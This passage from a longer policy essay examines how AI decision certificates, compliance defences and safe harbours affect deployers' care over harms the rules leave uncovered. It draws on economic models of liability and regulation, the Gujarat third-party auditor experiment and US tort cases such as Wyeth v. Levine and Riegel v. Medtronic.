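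The analogy with a decision certificate is loose. The bodies Ball proposes would certify a developer's practices as a whole, not single decisions, and the protection would go to the developer, not to, say, a hospital using its model. No one has shown that the bargain works, although Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 creating a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems.

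### Regulators and juries

The protection in Ball's scheme rewards a developer for doing more than the law requires. In the older case for a compliance defence, meeting the law's requirements is sometimes enough, because the regulator has already judged the risk and is likely to judge it better than a jury. Viscusi, Rowland and colleagues (1994) make this case for medicines in *Deterring Inefficient Pharmaceutical Litigation*. They argue that tort law should reduce risks only where regulation deters them inadequately. They think the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already deters the risks of medicines adequately, and conclude that lawsuits should serve only to make manufacturers comply with its rules.

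Schwartz, Goldberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Federal & State Safety Regulations on Liability*, make the comparison with juries in more detail. They wrote for the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for US state legislators, and they openly advocate the defence. They point out that a jury sees the patient a drug injured but none of the patients it helped. Their main example is Diana Levine, a musician who lost her forearm after a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly and it entered an artery. A jury found the FDA-approved warning inadequate. Schwartz and colleagues expect a stronger warning to discourage doctors from using a method that brings faster relief when a slow drip has failed. Similarly, they argue that stronger warnings about suicide might lead people who need antidepressants to stop taking them.

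More care over one harm can increase another, so a manufacturer that responds to every lawsuit may not make patients safer overall. A regulator can do better if it weighs both harms, but Schwartz and colleagues' own notes on Phenergan cast doubt on whether the FDA did. The FDA suggested different warnings about arterial injection in 1987, and the manufacturer submitted a revised label in 1988. The FDA did not reply, and in 1996 it told the manufacturer to keep the existing wording, without addressing the earlier submission. The agency may have had good reasons, but its approval alone doesn't show that it compared the two warnings.

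The defence also has weaker forms. Schwartz and colleagues' model bill lets a state choose between no liability, a rebuttable presumption and a bar on punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. To overcome the presumption, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the regulation was wholly inadequate or that the company had misled or bribed the regulator. Schwarz and Behrens report in *The American Law Institute's Reporters' Study on Enterprise Responsibility for Personal Injury* that the Institute, a private body that drafts influential statements of US law, published a study by its reporters in 1991 that recommended protection from punitive damages for products that met federal standards. Injured people could still claim for medical bills and lost wages, so firms would keep most of their ordinary reason to take care. Abraham and colleagues,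 who were among the study's reporters, recount that the Institute's Council avoided the study's policy questions and chose to restate existing doctrine.

This argument applies to certificates only if a regulator writes the rules. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design the organisation chooses its own rules, so a hospital with a valid certificate may have met a standard that no outside expert has examined. A health agency could write the rules instead. But if it wrote only the five in the prescribing example, it would have made no judgement about doses for patients with weak kidneys, and a court would have nothing to defer to on that question.

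Schwartz and colleagues accept a version of this limit, since they would protect a company only when the harm arises from the aspect of the product or service that the government regulated. On a narrow reading, this protects the hospital against claims about its check on drug interactions but not against claims about the dose. The hospital's lawyers would argue for a broader reading, in which the regulated aspect was the prescription as a whole. That would take away much of the hospital's reason to review doses, which the narrow reading leaves intact. Even on the narrow reading, the defence only preserves care over uncovered harm and gives the hospital no new reason to increase it.

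### Certificates as proof of diligence or as a market signal

Some recent proposals would have a certificate demonstrate care more broadly. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a signed certificate that permits an AI system to operate in one setting, such as a single clinical function in one hospital. An assessor would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. In high-risk settings, every score would have to reach a threshold, so good records could not make up for weak control. (Saparning defines risk as expected harm but requires a high score, so a high risk score would have to mean low expected harm.) Authorities could withdraw the certificate after a serious incident or if the system changed.

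Saparning calls the result a "machine-verifiable standard of due diligence", meaning that a deployer could use it in court to show that it had assessed the risks and tested its controls. Insurers would enforce the scheme by refusing to cover uncertified systems. The scheme covers much more than Salfeld-Nebgen's five rules, and the threat of losing the certificate after an incident gives a deployer some reason to prevent harms that the assessor missed. But an insurer demands care because it expects to pay when a patient wins a claim. If the certificate persuades courts to reject those claims, the insurer has less reason to insist on dose review. The insurance argument therefore works best if the certificate is only evidence of care, which a patient can rebut. Saparning proposes the scheme but reports no field test of it.

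Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, want certificates to attract customers and investors rather than to protect deployers in court. They share the critics' worry that companies will do no more than minimum standards require, because a company that does more can't prove it to buyers. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. They propose independent certification in tiers, with higher tiers for companies that produce stronger evidence of good results in use.

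They also point out that liability can discourage care. A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives plaintiffs evidence, and a known risk that it failed to fix may hurt it more in court than one it never recorded. A hospital might therefore avoid studying its near misses, although they are among the best sources of information about harms that no rule yet covers. Because it concerns the search for such harms, this is a stronger argument for legal protection than the need for clear rules. But it supports only a narrow protection, since a law could keep a hospital's internal safety reviews out of court while still letting patients sue over their injuries.

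Certifying results would more directly reward care to prevent harms that the rules don't cover. A hospital whose certificate depended on how its patients fared would benefit from preventing kidney injuries even if no rule covered them. By contrast, a program issues a decision certificate before anyone knows how the patient will respond. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that no mature, widely used measures exist for whether AI systems benefit the people they affect. They also concede that many buyers choose on price, convenience, speed or brand, so certification might change little unless procurement rules, investors and insurers took it into account.

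## The view that the result depends on what the certificate does to liability

People who expect certificates to weaken care and people who expect them to raise it often have different legal rules in mind. On a third view, a certificate is useful, or at worst harmless, as evidence about the constraints it covers, but does damage when the law lets it excuse failures outside them. Suppose two patients sue the hospital, one over a drug interaction and the other over a dose that failing kidneys could not clear. In the first case, the certificate helps the court by showing that the hospital ran the interaction check and what the result was. In the second, the certificate is irrelevant, and on this view the law should give it no weight.

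Weil and Arnold (2025) apply this view to AI developers in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They accept that a company can already point to good practice as evidence of reasonable care. But they object to broad safe harbours in return for fairly light measures, such as transparency and third-party verification, because a protected company would have much less reason to take precautions that the law does not spell out. They argue that nobody yet knows the right precautions for AI, and that liability gives a company a reason to look for them and makes it pay in proportion to the harm that occurs.

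*Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), says that information about AI systems can help injured people bring cases and help companies defend against them. For example, the kidney patient's lawyer could use the hospital's log to show that the program never checked the dose.

In the two-task model, a certificate that serves only as evidence doesn't change the saving from care over uncovered harm (*b*), while a safe harbour for the whole prescription reduces it. The third view is therefore mainly about the certificate's effect on liability. But even the evidence-only certificate halved care over uncovered harm in the model when the two kinds of care were substitutes.

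### Why a minimum standard needs liability behind it

Economists worked out the case for combining rules with liability long before AI. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), which became the journal article *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), each party spends *x* on care, which lowers the chance *p(x)* of an accident. An accident does harm *h*. The best spending for society minimises

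x + p(x)h

so a party that could do more harm should spend more. Each party knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies among them. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everybody, and the best single standard suits a party of average danger. Safer parties then spend too much and more dangerous ones too little.

Liability has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A party that faces lawsuits minimises

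x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is the value of the party's assets. The party takes its own *h* into account, but it spends too little because some victims won't sue and because it can't lose more than it owns.

In Shavell's numerical example, a party that spends *x* dollars on care has a e^(−x/10) chance of an accident, and the harm an accident would do, *h*, is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000. Ideal spending ranges from $69 for the safest party to $92 for the most dangerous. If regulation is used alone, the best standard requires every party to spend $86.12. If the parties also face liability, have $80,000 each and can expect 90% of victims to sue, the best standard drops to $70. Only parties that could do less than about $13,000 of harm spend just the required $70. The others spend more to limit their liability, up to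 $89 for the most dangerous.

This is a problem for safe harbours, because the standard can be as low as $70 only if liability still makes the more dangerous parties spend more than that. If a legislature gave immunity to everyone who met the $70 standard, the most dangerous party would cut its spending from $89 to $70. By the same formula, its expected harm would rise from $14 to $91. A legislature that wanted to grant immunity would first have to raise the standard to $86.12, and even then the most dangerous parties would take less care than they should. The five prescribing rules look like a $70 standard, since they are basic checks that don't account for how fragile a hospital's patients are.

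This matters only if liability is a real threat. When parties own $60,000 and only half of victims sue, the best standard in Shavell's example is again $86.12, and liability adds no further care. Patients may sue far less often. If they filed one claim for every 7.5 negligent injuries, as in the Harvard study of New York hospitals, liability would not lead anyone in the example to spend more than $72 on care. A compliance defence would then not reduce care, provided the regulator had set the standard at $86.12.

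Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's argument depends on courts repeating the same error indefinitely. If only half of victims sue, a court could double the damages. Schmitz proves that if courts correct damages in this way and all parties are equally wealthy, either regulation or liability alone does at least as well as both together. Using both can still help when wealth varies, because the standard controls parties too poor to pay damages, while liability controls rich ones. A blanket safe harbour would therefore reduce care only slightly at a small, uninsured clinic that would go bankrupt before paying a large judgment, but much more at a wealthy hospital group.

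The analogy with certificates is imperfect because Shavell models only one kind of care, which a party can take more or less of, while reviewing doses and checking for interactions are different tasks. Shavell's point about information applies better, since a hospital knows how many of its patients have weak kidneys and a regulator writing a general rule doesn't. But Shavell also considers a danger that the regulator can see and the parties underestimate, and in that case the best joint standard rises from $70 to $81. A health agency that collects reports from hundreds of hospitals might see such dangers.

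Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen support using liability and regulation together for another reason in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987), a working paper whose final version appeared in 1990. In their model, every victim sues and every firm can pay, but the firm faces a vague legal standard like the one Calfee and Craswell analysed. The firm takes too little care if the uncertainty is large enough and too much if it is small enough. A known minimum standard then raises the firm's care, possibly to well above the minimum.

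The hospital with the vague standard, from the earlier table of spending on dose review, is an example. If a third of its victims sue, its cheapest choice is to spend 100 (in thousands of dollars), which has an expected cost of 260, against 267 for spending 200. A regulator then sets a minimum of 100, which the hospital already meets. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the hospital rules out any court standard below the minimum and scales up the chances of the rest. The chance that a court finds 200 too low rises from 50% to 62.5%, and the chance that it finds 100 too low rises from 80% to 100%. Spending 100 now has an expected cost of 300, against 283 for spending 200, so the hospital moves to 200, the best level for it and its patients together. They therefore conclude that a minimum backed by liability should usually sit below the ideal level of care. If a firm is already too cautious,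 the minimum makes the outcome worse.

The result depends on how courts respond to the minimum, as Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge. If courts that would have demanded less than 100 now demand exactly 100, the chance that they find 100 or 200 too low doesn't change, and the hospital stays at 100. If the law makes the minimum a safe harbour, the hospital has no legal reason to go beyond it. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, describe its claims as conjectures and set out to complete the argument. Schmitz later pointed out that a regulator in this model could require the ideal level and do without liability.

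Logue (2010), in *Coordinating Sanctions in Tort*, argues that compliance should end liability altogether only if the standard is exactly right for everyone it covers and the regulator fully enforces it. Suppose an activity carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100,000 injury, an expected harm of $100. A $5 precaution lowers the expected harm to $80 for every firm. For some firms a further $25 removes the remaining risk, while for others removing it would cost more than $80. If the regulator can't tell the firms apart, it should require the $5 precaution and let courts decide afterwards which firms should have spent the other $25. A safe harbour for spending $5 would remove the reason to spend the additional $25.

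For a hospital with many kidney patients, dose review is like the extra $25. Logue's argument depends on courts identifying such hospitals accurately and on hospitals predicting what courts will decide. Logue also accepts that if only 1% of firms needed the extra precaution, finding them through lawsuits would probably cost more than it was worth.

### Why a vendor stops at the visible minimum

Deployers usually buy their AI systems, so it is up to the vendor to take much of the care over harm that isn't covered. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, complains in a model liability bill that the developers of the most advanced models routinely use contracts with business customers to disclaim liability and shift it downstream. If the vendor has passed its liability to the hospital and a safe harbour then protects the hospital, the injured patient may have nobody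 to sue.

Burnat and Davidson model how the vendor and the deployer affect each other. The vendor first chooses *auditability*, meaning how easily others can examine its system, and *mitigation*, its work to reduce harm. The deployer sees both choices, decides whether to buy, and then chooses how much to monitor. A regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence. In their worked example,

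chance of harm = 0.6 − e

chance of evidence = 1 − exp(−t − m)

where *e* is mitigation, *t* is auditability and *m* is monitoring. The deployer buys only if *t* is at least 0.2, the minimum that its purchasing rules or a certification scheme require.

The vendor chooses exactly 0.2 because a lower figure would lose the sale, and a higher one would cost money and produce more evidence against the vendor without winning more business. Mitigation also costs money, but it lowers the chance of harm and so the expected penalty. The vendor therefore buys it only up to the point where the saving in penalties covers the cost, and that point depends on how likely evidence is. If switching vendors is expensive, the deployer has less use for evidence because it can't credibly threaten to leave or demand compensation. It then monitors less, which lowers the vendor's expected penalty, so the vendor mitigates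 less.

Ideal mitigation in the example is 0.60, which removes all harm. Burnat and Davidson compare three settings:

| | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching, no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audits | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Auditability is 0.2 in every row, so a buyer who looked only at visible compliance could not tell the safe vendor from the dangerous one. The result in the last row comes from the audits. Burnat and Davidson set their strength to 1, but 0.42 would remove all harm, whether or not switching was easy. Harm reaches exactly zero because Burnat and Davidson assume that each unit of mitigation removes the same amount of risk until none is left, which is unlikely to be true of a real AI system. The model is theoretical and uses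 no data, and they call the example "illustrative rather than calibrated".

It does suggest that protecting the deployer could make the vendor less careful. If a blanket shield meant that the deployer in the second row lost nothing when harm occurred, the deployer would stop monitoring. By the same equations, the vendor's mitigation would drop from 0.33 to 0.18, and expected harm would rise from 0.27 to 0.42. The two-task model omits this effect because it has only one decision-maker.

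Burnat and Davidson also examine liability that depends directly on harm. In their equations, it raises mitigation as much as an equally strong audit does, and the vendor can't weaken it by keeping its system hard to examine. A safe harbour that blocked injury claims would remove this incentive. They call harm-based liability a stylised benchmark because real claimants usually have to prove a defect and its connection to the injury, which may require evidence the vendor holds.

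### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the model, audits remove all harm only because the auditors are independent. Burnat and Davidson warn that audits captured by the vendor would add little. Good field evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The penalties looked severe, since the state could strike off a dishonest auditor and close a plant that filed no report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the price of an audit was often less than the cost of taking the readings.

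Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They changed four things for a randomly chosen half of the plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- An independent agency repeated a random sample of the readings without warning.
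- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The changes made such false reports 80% less likely. Duflo and colleagues found the same improvement when they compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so it did not come from using more honest auditors. Pollution from the plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

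The auditors measured the same pollutants that the law limited, so these results correspond to care over certified constraints. The experiment did not examine harms outside the audit. It showed that the incentives of whoever supplies the evidence can determine whether a certificate is true, and that plants took more care once the evidence was reliable. A program checks the rules for a decision certificate, but someone still has to choose and pay the drug-interaction service. If the hospital chooses and pays, a service that reports fewer problems may win more business.

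### What insurers stand to lose

Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that some proposals for AI would repeat Gujarat's mistake. Weil sees a conflict of interest in letting developers pick their own certifiers, even licensed ones, and would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

Insurance can encourage care only if injured people can sue. Weil and Arnold point out that a law requiring companies to buy insurance does not solve the problem, because premiums stop tracking the risk once a safe harbour blocks claims. If patients can still sue, the insurer has a reason to charge less for a safer system. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* takes this argument from the British trade body techUK.

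Many insurers may not want to cover AI. *The coverage gap* reports that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for most US commercial insurers, has published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but that they can't price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

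Better information about deployers could bring some insurers back. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends licensed verifiers and auditable standards so that insurers don't have to guess at the risk. Decision certificates could give insurers a reliable record of what each system checked. They would help less with simultaneous losses. If a thousand hospitals used the same five rules, none of their certificates would cover kidney doses, and one fault in a shared model could injure patients at all of them.

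### Limits that preserve the reward for care

A legislature that wants to reward certificates without lowering *b* can limit the protection in several ways:

| Limit on the protection | What keeps *b* from falling | How *b* can still fall |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only the certified risk | Patients can still sue over every uncovered harm | A court reads the certified risk too broadly |
| Excludes known dangers | A complaint or near miss restores liability for that danger | The deployer avoids finding out |
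| Rebuttable | A patient who can prove carelessness still wins | Some valid claims fail for lack of proof |
| Expires | Full liability returns unless the deployer meets updated rules | Claims stay blocked until the expiry date |
| Requires incident reports | Reports supply evidence for claims, and hiding an incident forfeits protection | Nobody detects or reports the incident |

Limiting protection to the certified risk best preserves care, because people can still sue over other harms. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan from the organisation Fathom under which AI companies could seek certification in one risk area, such as children's safety, in exchange for some protection from liability. If the protection covered only that area, a company certified for children's safety would still have to defend itself against an adult's claim over fraud. For the hospital, the law would have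 to make protection depend on what caused the injury.

A presumption over the whole prescription could reduce care substantially even if it is rebuttable. Suppose it defeats one in ten valid claims over uncovered harm, cutting *b* from 1 to 0.9. In the two-task model, with *a* at 1.5 and the two kinds of care as substitutes (*k* = 0.5), care to prevent uncovered harm falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If the presumption defeats one in four valid claims, that care falls to zero. If the two kinds of care don't interact, care to prevent uncovered harm falls only in proportion to *b*. A legislature could avoid the problem by applying the presumption only to the certified constraints.

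Excluding known dangers from a certificate's protection rewards a hospital for acting on complaints, but also gives it a reason not to collect them. The law could also exclude dangers that a reasonable hospital would have discovered. A court would then have to decide what was reasonable, much as in an ordinary negligence case, so the certificate would give the hospital little certainty.

If the protection expires, a regulator can respond to patient injuries by adding a rule about kidney function at renewal. Expiry works best alongside incident reports, since the regulator needs to know about the injuries. Burnat and Davidson find that reporting leads a vendor to mitigate more even when the vendor controls other evidence, but they caution that a reporting duty does little if its scope is narrow or follow-up is weak.

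### Whether limited protection would work in practice

One objection is that firms won't bother to earn protection this weak. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make errors, the risk of litigation discourages firms from innovation and other activity that would benefit society. They conclude that compliance should end liability entirely in some situations and only reduce penalties in others. A hospital that feared unpredictable juries might refuse to use an AI agent, even one that made fewer prescribing errors than its doctors. Ball, too, expected some developers to turn down a mere presumption. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, stalled in 2025. Fathom's co-founder then told Axios that a new version would change the type of protection it offered.

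A legislature does less harm by offering too little protection to attract hospitals than by offering too much. If a hospital declines limited protection, *b* does not change, so its patients miss out on any extra care over the certified constraints but lose no care over uncovered harm. Broader protection would attract more hospitals but would lower *b* in each of them. That could be worthwhile if the rules covered most of the serious dangers, or if the AI agent was much safer than the practice it replaced.

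The other objection is that courts may not respect the limits. Rose-Ackerman, in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, compares two 1993 federal appeals court rulings on labelling laws with very similar wording. One court held that the pesticide law blocked lawsuits over whether a label was adequate. The other, in a case about exploding paint thinner, blocked only claims that a label meeting the federal standard should have been stronger. People could still sue over labels that broke the standard. A deployer chooses its care according to what it expects to pay, so the prospect of a broad reading would lower *b* before any court ruled on a safe harbour.

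Rose-Ackerman goes further than the third view allows. She thinks that when an agency sets fixed safety standards, negligence law should treat meeting them as all that due care requires, because a court that demands more upsets the agency's balance of costs and benefits. Like the other arguments for deferring to regulators, this is persuasive only when the agency has weighed the risk in question.

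A statute could make the limits clearer by stating that a certificate has no effect on claims about diagnosis or dose. Certificates also have an advantage over labels, because their rules are written in a formal language and the log records which ones the program applied. A court could therefore establish fairly easily that no rule concerned the dose. It would be harder to decide what caused the injury if the patient had weak kidneys and was also taking a second drug that interacted with the first, and the hospital's protection would depend on the answer.

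## Do courts treat compliance as a complete defence?

The liability channel depends on deployers expecting a certificate to protect them from claims over harm it doesn't cover. In the United States, they usually have little reason to expect that. Unless a statute provides otherwise, compliance with a safety rule is only one piece of evidence that a defendant took reasonable care. The injured person can still win by showing that a careful organisation would have done more. A hospital could show a jury a valid certificate and still lose to the patient with failing kidneys. But this principle has large exceptions, and judges may defer to visible procedures more than it suggests.

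### The ordinary rule

The US Supreme Court gave the basic reasoning in *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), a case about an accident at a railway crossing. The railway had taken the precautions that a statute required, but the Court held that legislators can't decide in advance what ordinary care will mean at every crossing, and left the question to the jury. Lawyers usually trace the modern rule to this decision, according to Geistfeld's *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (2014).

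Courts treat industry custom in much the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radio receivers missed a storm warning. The industry didn't customarily carry them, but Judge Learned Hand found the owners negligent because an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". By the same reasoning, a bank couldn't excuse skipping a cheap fraud check by showing that other banks skip it too.

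Courts may give hospitals more leeway. They judge doctors by what members of the profession in good standing ordinarily do, as Hurwitz and Lu explain in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026). If most hospitals stopped reviewing doses on certified prescriptions, a hospital that was sued could argue that it had done what competent hospitals do. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that AI companies will get similar deference, because AI engineers don't belong to a licensed, self-regulating profession.

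The history of X-rays shows how a form of evidence can become standard medical practice. US courts began admitting X-ray images in 1897, and surgeons were soon advised to take them in difficult cases, if only for their own protection. Certificates could spread for the same reason. But an X-ray taken to protect the surgeon also showed where the bone was broken, while a certificate about age and licences contains no information about the patient's kidneys.

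The American Law Institute set out the ordinary rule for products in section 4 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective. A court may count compliance in the product's favour but may still find the product defective. Both parts of the rule apply only to "the risks sought to be reduced" by the statute or regulation.

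That limit matters a lot when the regulation doesn't cover the harm that occurred. Suppose a regulation required AI prescribing software to check for drug interactions. If a patient sued the vendor over an interaction, compliance would count in the vendor's favour. If the patient sued over a dose that failing kidneys couldn't clear, compliance would carry no weight under section 4, because the regulation was aimed at a different risk. This is close to what supporters of limited protection want, and in many states it needs no new law.

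The analogy is imperfect because section 4 covers products and government rules. A claim about the hospital's own conduct would fall under the Institute's older negligence rule, which doesn't excuse a compliant defendant if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. If the hospital wrote the five prescribing rules itself, a court would probably treat them as company policy, which carries less weight than a regulation.

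### What 107 cases show

To find out how courts treat standards in practice, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", and for the names of standards bodies in cases about safer designs. They read the results and kept 107 cases that discussed in substance how a standard bore on the decision. They use "standard" broadly, to include regulations, industry standards, company policies and custom.

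Courts almost never treat compliance as conclusive, and they rarely hold a defendant liable just for breaking a standard. In *Walter Family Grain Growers* (2022), for example, a Washington appeals court rejected the argument that regulations set the standard of care. In *Jablonski v. Ford* (2011), the Illinois Supreme Court accepted that a jury could consider Ford's compliance, but held that compliance didn't rule out liability.

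Compliance still helped some defendants, especially when the injured person couldn't describe a safer alternative or offer other evidence of danger. It also tended to defeat claims for punitive damages. One court dismissed a punitive claim before trial because the forklift involved met industry and workplace standards. A certificate might therefore reduce what a hospital expects to pay in the worst cases, even if it can't defeat the patient's claim for compensation.

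Company policies can also help plaintiffs. Courts have accepted a company's departure from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence. A hospital that overrode a failed check would have created a signed record of doing so.

Hurwitz and Lu say that their survey's sample is not comprehensive and is too small for statistical analysis. They give categories of results with examples, but don't count how often each result occurred. They also looked only at reported decisions, so cases that settled quietly are missing. If defendants with strong compliance evidence tend to settle cheaply, or if lawyers decline to take cases against them, the survey would understate how much compliance protects them.

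Hurwitz and a research assistant collected and summarised the cases, and Hurwitz outlined the analysis. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro then looked for further patterns and drafted the survey and the part on AI, which Hurwitz revised. Hurwitz also tested the model, for instance by telling it that at least one citation was wrong and asking it to find the error. Some mistakes seem to remain. One footnote cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which appears to merge two separate cases discussed elsewhere in the article. The main finding doesn't depend on such details, since Geistfeld and the Restatement describe the same rule, but anyone relying on a particular case should check it.

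Hurwitz and Lu predict that AI standards will serve mainly as evidence in lawsuits. Experts will use them to explain what competent development looks like, and injured people will use them to show that a precaution was feasible. Courts are unlikely to treat them as safe harbours, because organisations are writing them before anyone has much experience of AI accidents. Courts find custom persuasive partly because it reflects what an industry has learned, and a new standard draws on little experience.

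*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), an early case, fits this prediction. The judge let Tesla cite an industry classification under which its driver-assistance system needed full-time human supervision, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. The classification defines levels of automation and is not a safety test, so the case is only a rough guide to how a jury would treat a certificate.

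Pennsylvania restricts the compliance defence more than most states do. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), its Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can't use compliance with regulations or industry standards to show that a design is safe when the test is whether the product's risks outweigh its usefulness. Such claims concern the product, and the court thought that compliance evidence would draw the jury's attention to the manufacturer's conduct. A vendor facing such a claim in Pennsylvania might not be able to show the jury its certificate. The ruling doesn't cover negligence claims, so a hospital sued for negligence could still use a certificate in its defence.

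### When compliance does end the case

The most powerful exception is *preemption*, in which federal law overrides a claim under state law. A court that finds preemption must dismiss the claim however careless the defendant was. Ausness (1996), in *The Case for a "Strong" Regulatory Compliance Defense*, reported that very few jurisdictions accepted compliance as a complete defence, but that manufacturers had used preemption to defeat claims over cigarette and pesticide labels, car designs and medical devices. Since then the Supreme Court has decided many more such cases, with mixed results:

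| Case | What federal law had done | Could the claim proceed? |
|---|---|---|
| *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) | Let a pacemaker part onto the market because it resembled existing devices | Yes |
| *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) | Deliberately let car makers choose between airbags and other restraints | No |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | Approved a heart catheter after a full safety review, under a statute that bars extra state requirements | No |
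| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | Approved the label of an anti-nausea drug | Yes |
| *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) | Let car makers choose between two types of seat belt | Yes |

In *Wyeth*, the Court held that FDA approval of Phenergan's label didn't by itself block the claim of Diana Levine, the musician injured by the drug. *Geier* and *Williamson* both concerned regulations that gave manufacturers a choice. The Court blocked the claim in *Geier* because it thought the regulator wanted a mix of restraints on the road, and a verdict requiring airbags would have defeated that purpose. In *Williamson*, it saw no such purpose behind letting manufacturers choose the type of seat belt, so it allowed the claim.

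If the FDA approved an AI prescribing system after a full review, *Riegel* might therefore protect the vendor against many claims about the system's design. The protection would come from the approval, not from the certificates the system issued. It wouldn't cover the hospital's own negligence in using the system, and rules that a hospital wrote for itself can't preempt any claims.

State legislatures have created other exceptions. The strongest that Hurwitz and Lu describe is a Michigan statute that, with a few exceptions, made the manufacturer of an FDA-approved drug immune from liability for that drug. The state's Supreme Court applied it in *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003). The statute was a true safe harbour, covering even harms the FDA had never considered.

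More often, states create a rebuttable presumption. Teresa Schwartz (1988), in *The Role of Federal Safety Regulations in Products Liability Actions*, listed statutes in Kansas, Tennessee and Utah that presumed a product safe if it met government standards, and one in New Jersey with a similar presumption for drug warnings. An injured person could overcome the Kansas presumption by proving that a reasonably prudent seller would have taken additional steps.

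A presumption like that changes little in a negligence case, because the injured person must already prove much the same thing. It matters more in strict liability, where liability depends on whether the product was dangerous, not whether the seller was careless. Schwartz objected that such presumptions would in effect abolish strict liability for products that complied. But a federal task force reported in 1978 that insurers were reluctant to predict any effect on jury verdicts from a stronger compliance defence.

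In a later Texas case, *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), Toyota relied on a statutory presumption in its favour because its car met federal safety standards. The appeals court allowed the other side to rebut the presumption with evidence that at least one of the standards was inadequate to protect the public. An AI deployer with the same kind of protection could still face liability if the rules it followed had gaps.

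### Minimum standards and settled questions

Geistfeld thinks one principle explains most of these results. Courts defer to a legislature or agency on the questions it has decided, and decide the remaining questions themselves. The outcome therefore depends on whether a rule sets a minimum or fully settles the safety question in the lawsuit.

Geistfeld uses the standard economic test of reasonable care. A defendant should take a precaution if

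B < PL

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose an interaction check costs $1 per prescription and prevents $5 of expected harm. An agency looks only at interactions and requires the check. Suppose also that a pharmacist's dose review costs $4 and prevents $6 of expected kidney harm. A court can accept everything the agency decided about interactions and still find the hospital negligent for skipping the dose review. The agency's rule is a minimum because the agency never considered the kidneys.

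Now suppose the agency considered requiring a dose review, but decided against it because the review would cost $9 and prevent $6 of harm. A patient who argues that the hospital should have reviewed the dose is asking the court to reject the agency's conclusion. A court that defers to the agency will dismiss the claim, which makes compliance a complete defence.

Even then, the defence can lapse for three reasons:

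- Someone invents a new precaution, such as software that reviews the dose for $1.
- An old precaution gets cheaper, so that a pharmacist's review now costs $5.
- Researchers discover that the danger is greater, and that the review would prevent $10 of harm.

In each case the precaution now costs less than the harm it prevents, and the agency's decision is no longer a defence to the patient's claim. All three changes are likely to happen often with AI, so a rule that settled a question when an agency wrote it might no longer settle it two years later. A deployer that relied on the rule would still have to take care, by watching for new dangers and cheaper precautions.

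Courts presume that a rule sets only a minimum unless the defendant proves that the agency settled the question. Critics such as the law professor Lars Noah complain that courts apply this presumption without examining it. Geistfeld replies that it is usually correct, since few agencies can study every risk of every product. Even for medicines, where the case for deference is strongest, a 2007 report by an FDA subcommittee found "serious scientific deficiencies" at the agency.

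Courts do not cite Geistfeld's principle, as he acknowledges, so a deployer can't be sure that a judge will follow it. But the commentary to section 4 of the Restatement is similar. It allows a court, but does not require it, to treat compliance as conclusive if the rule is recent, addresses the very issue in dispute, and came out of a full, fair and expert process.

On this test, the five prescribing rules are plainly a minimum where doses are concerned, whoever wrote them.

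### Judges who defer anyway

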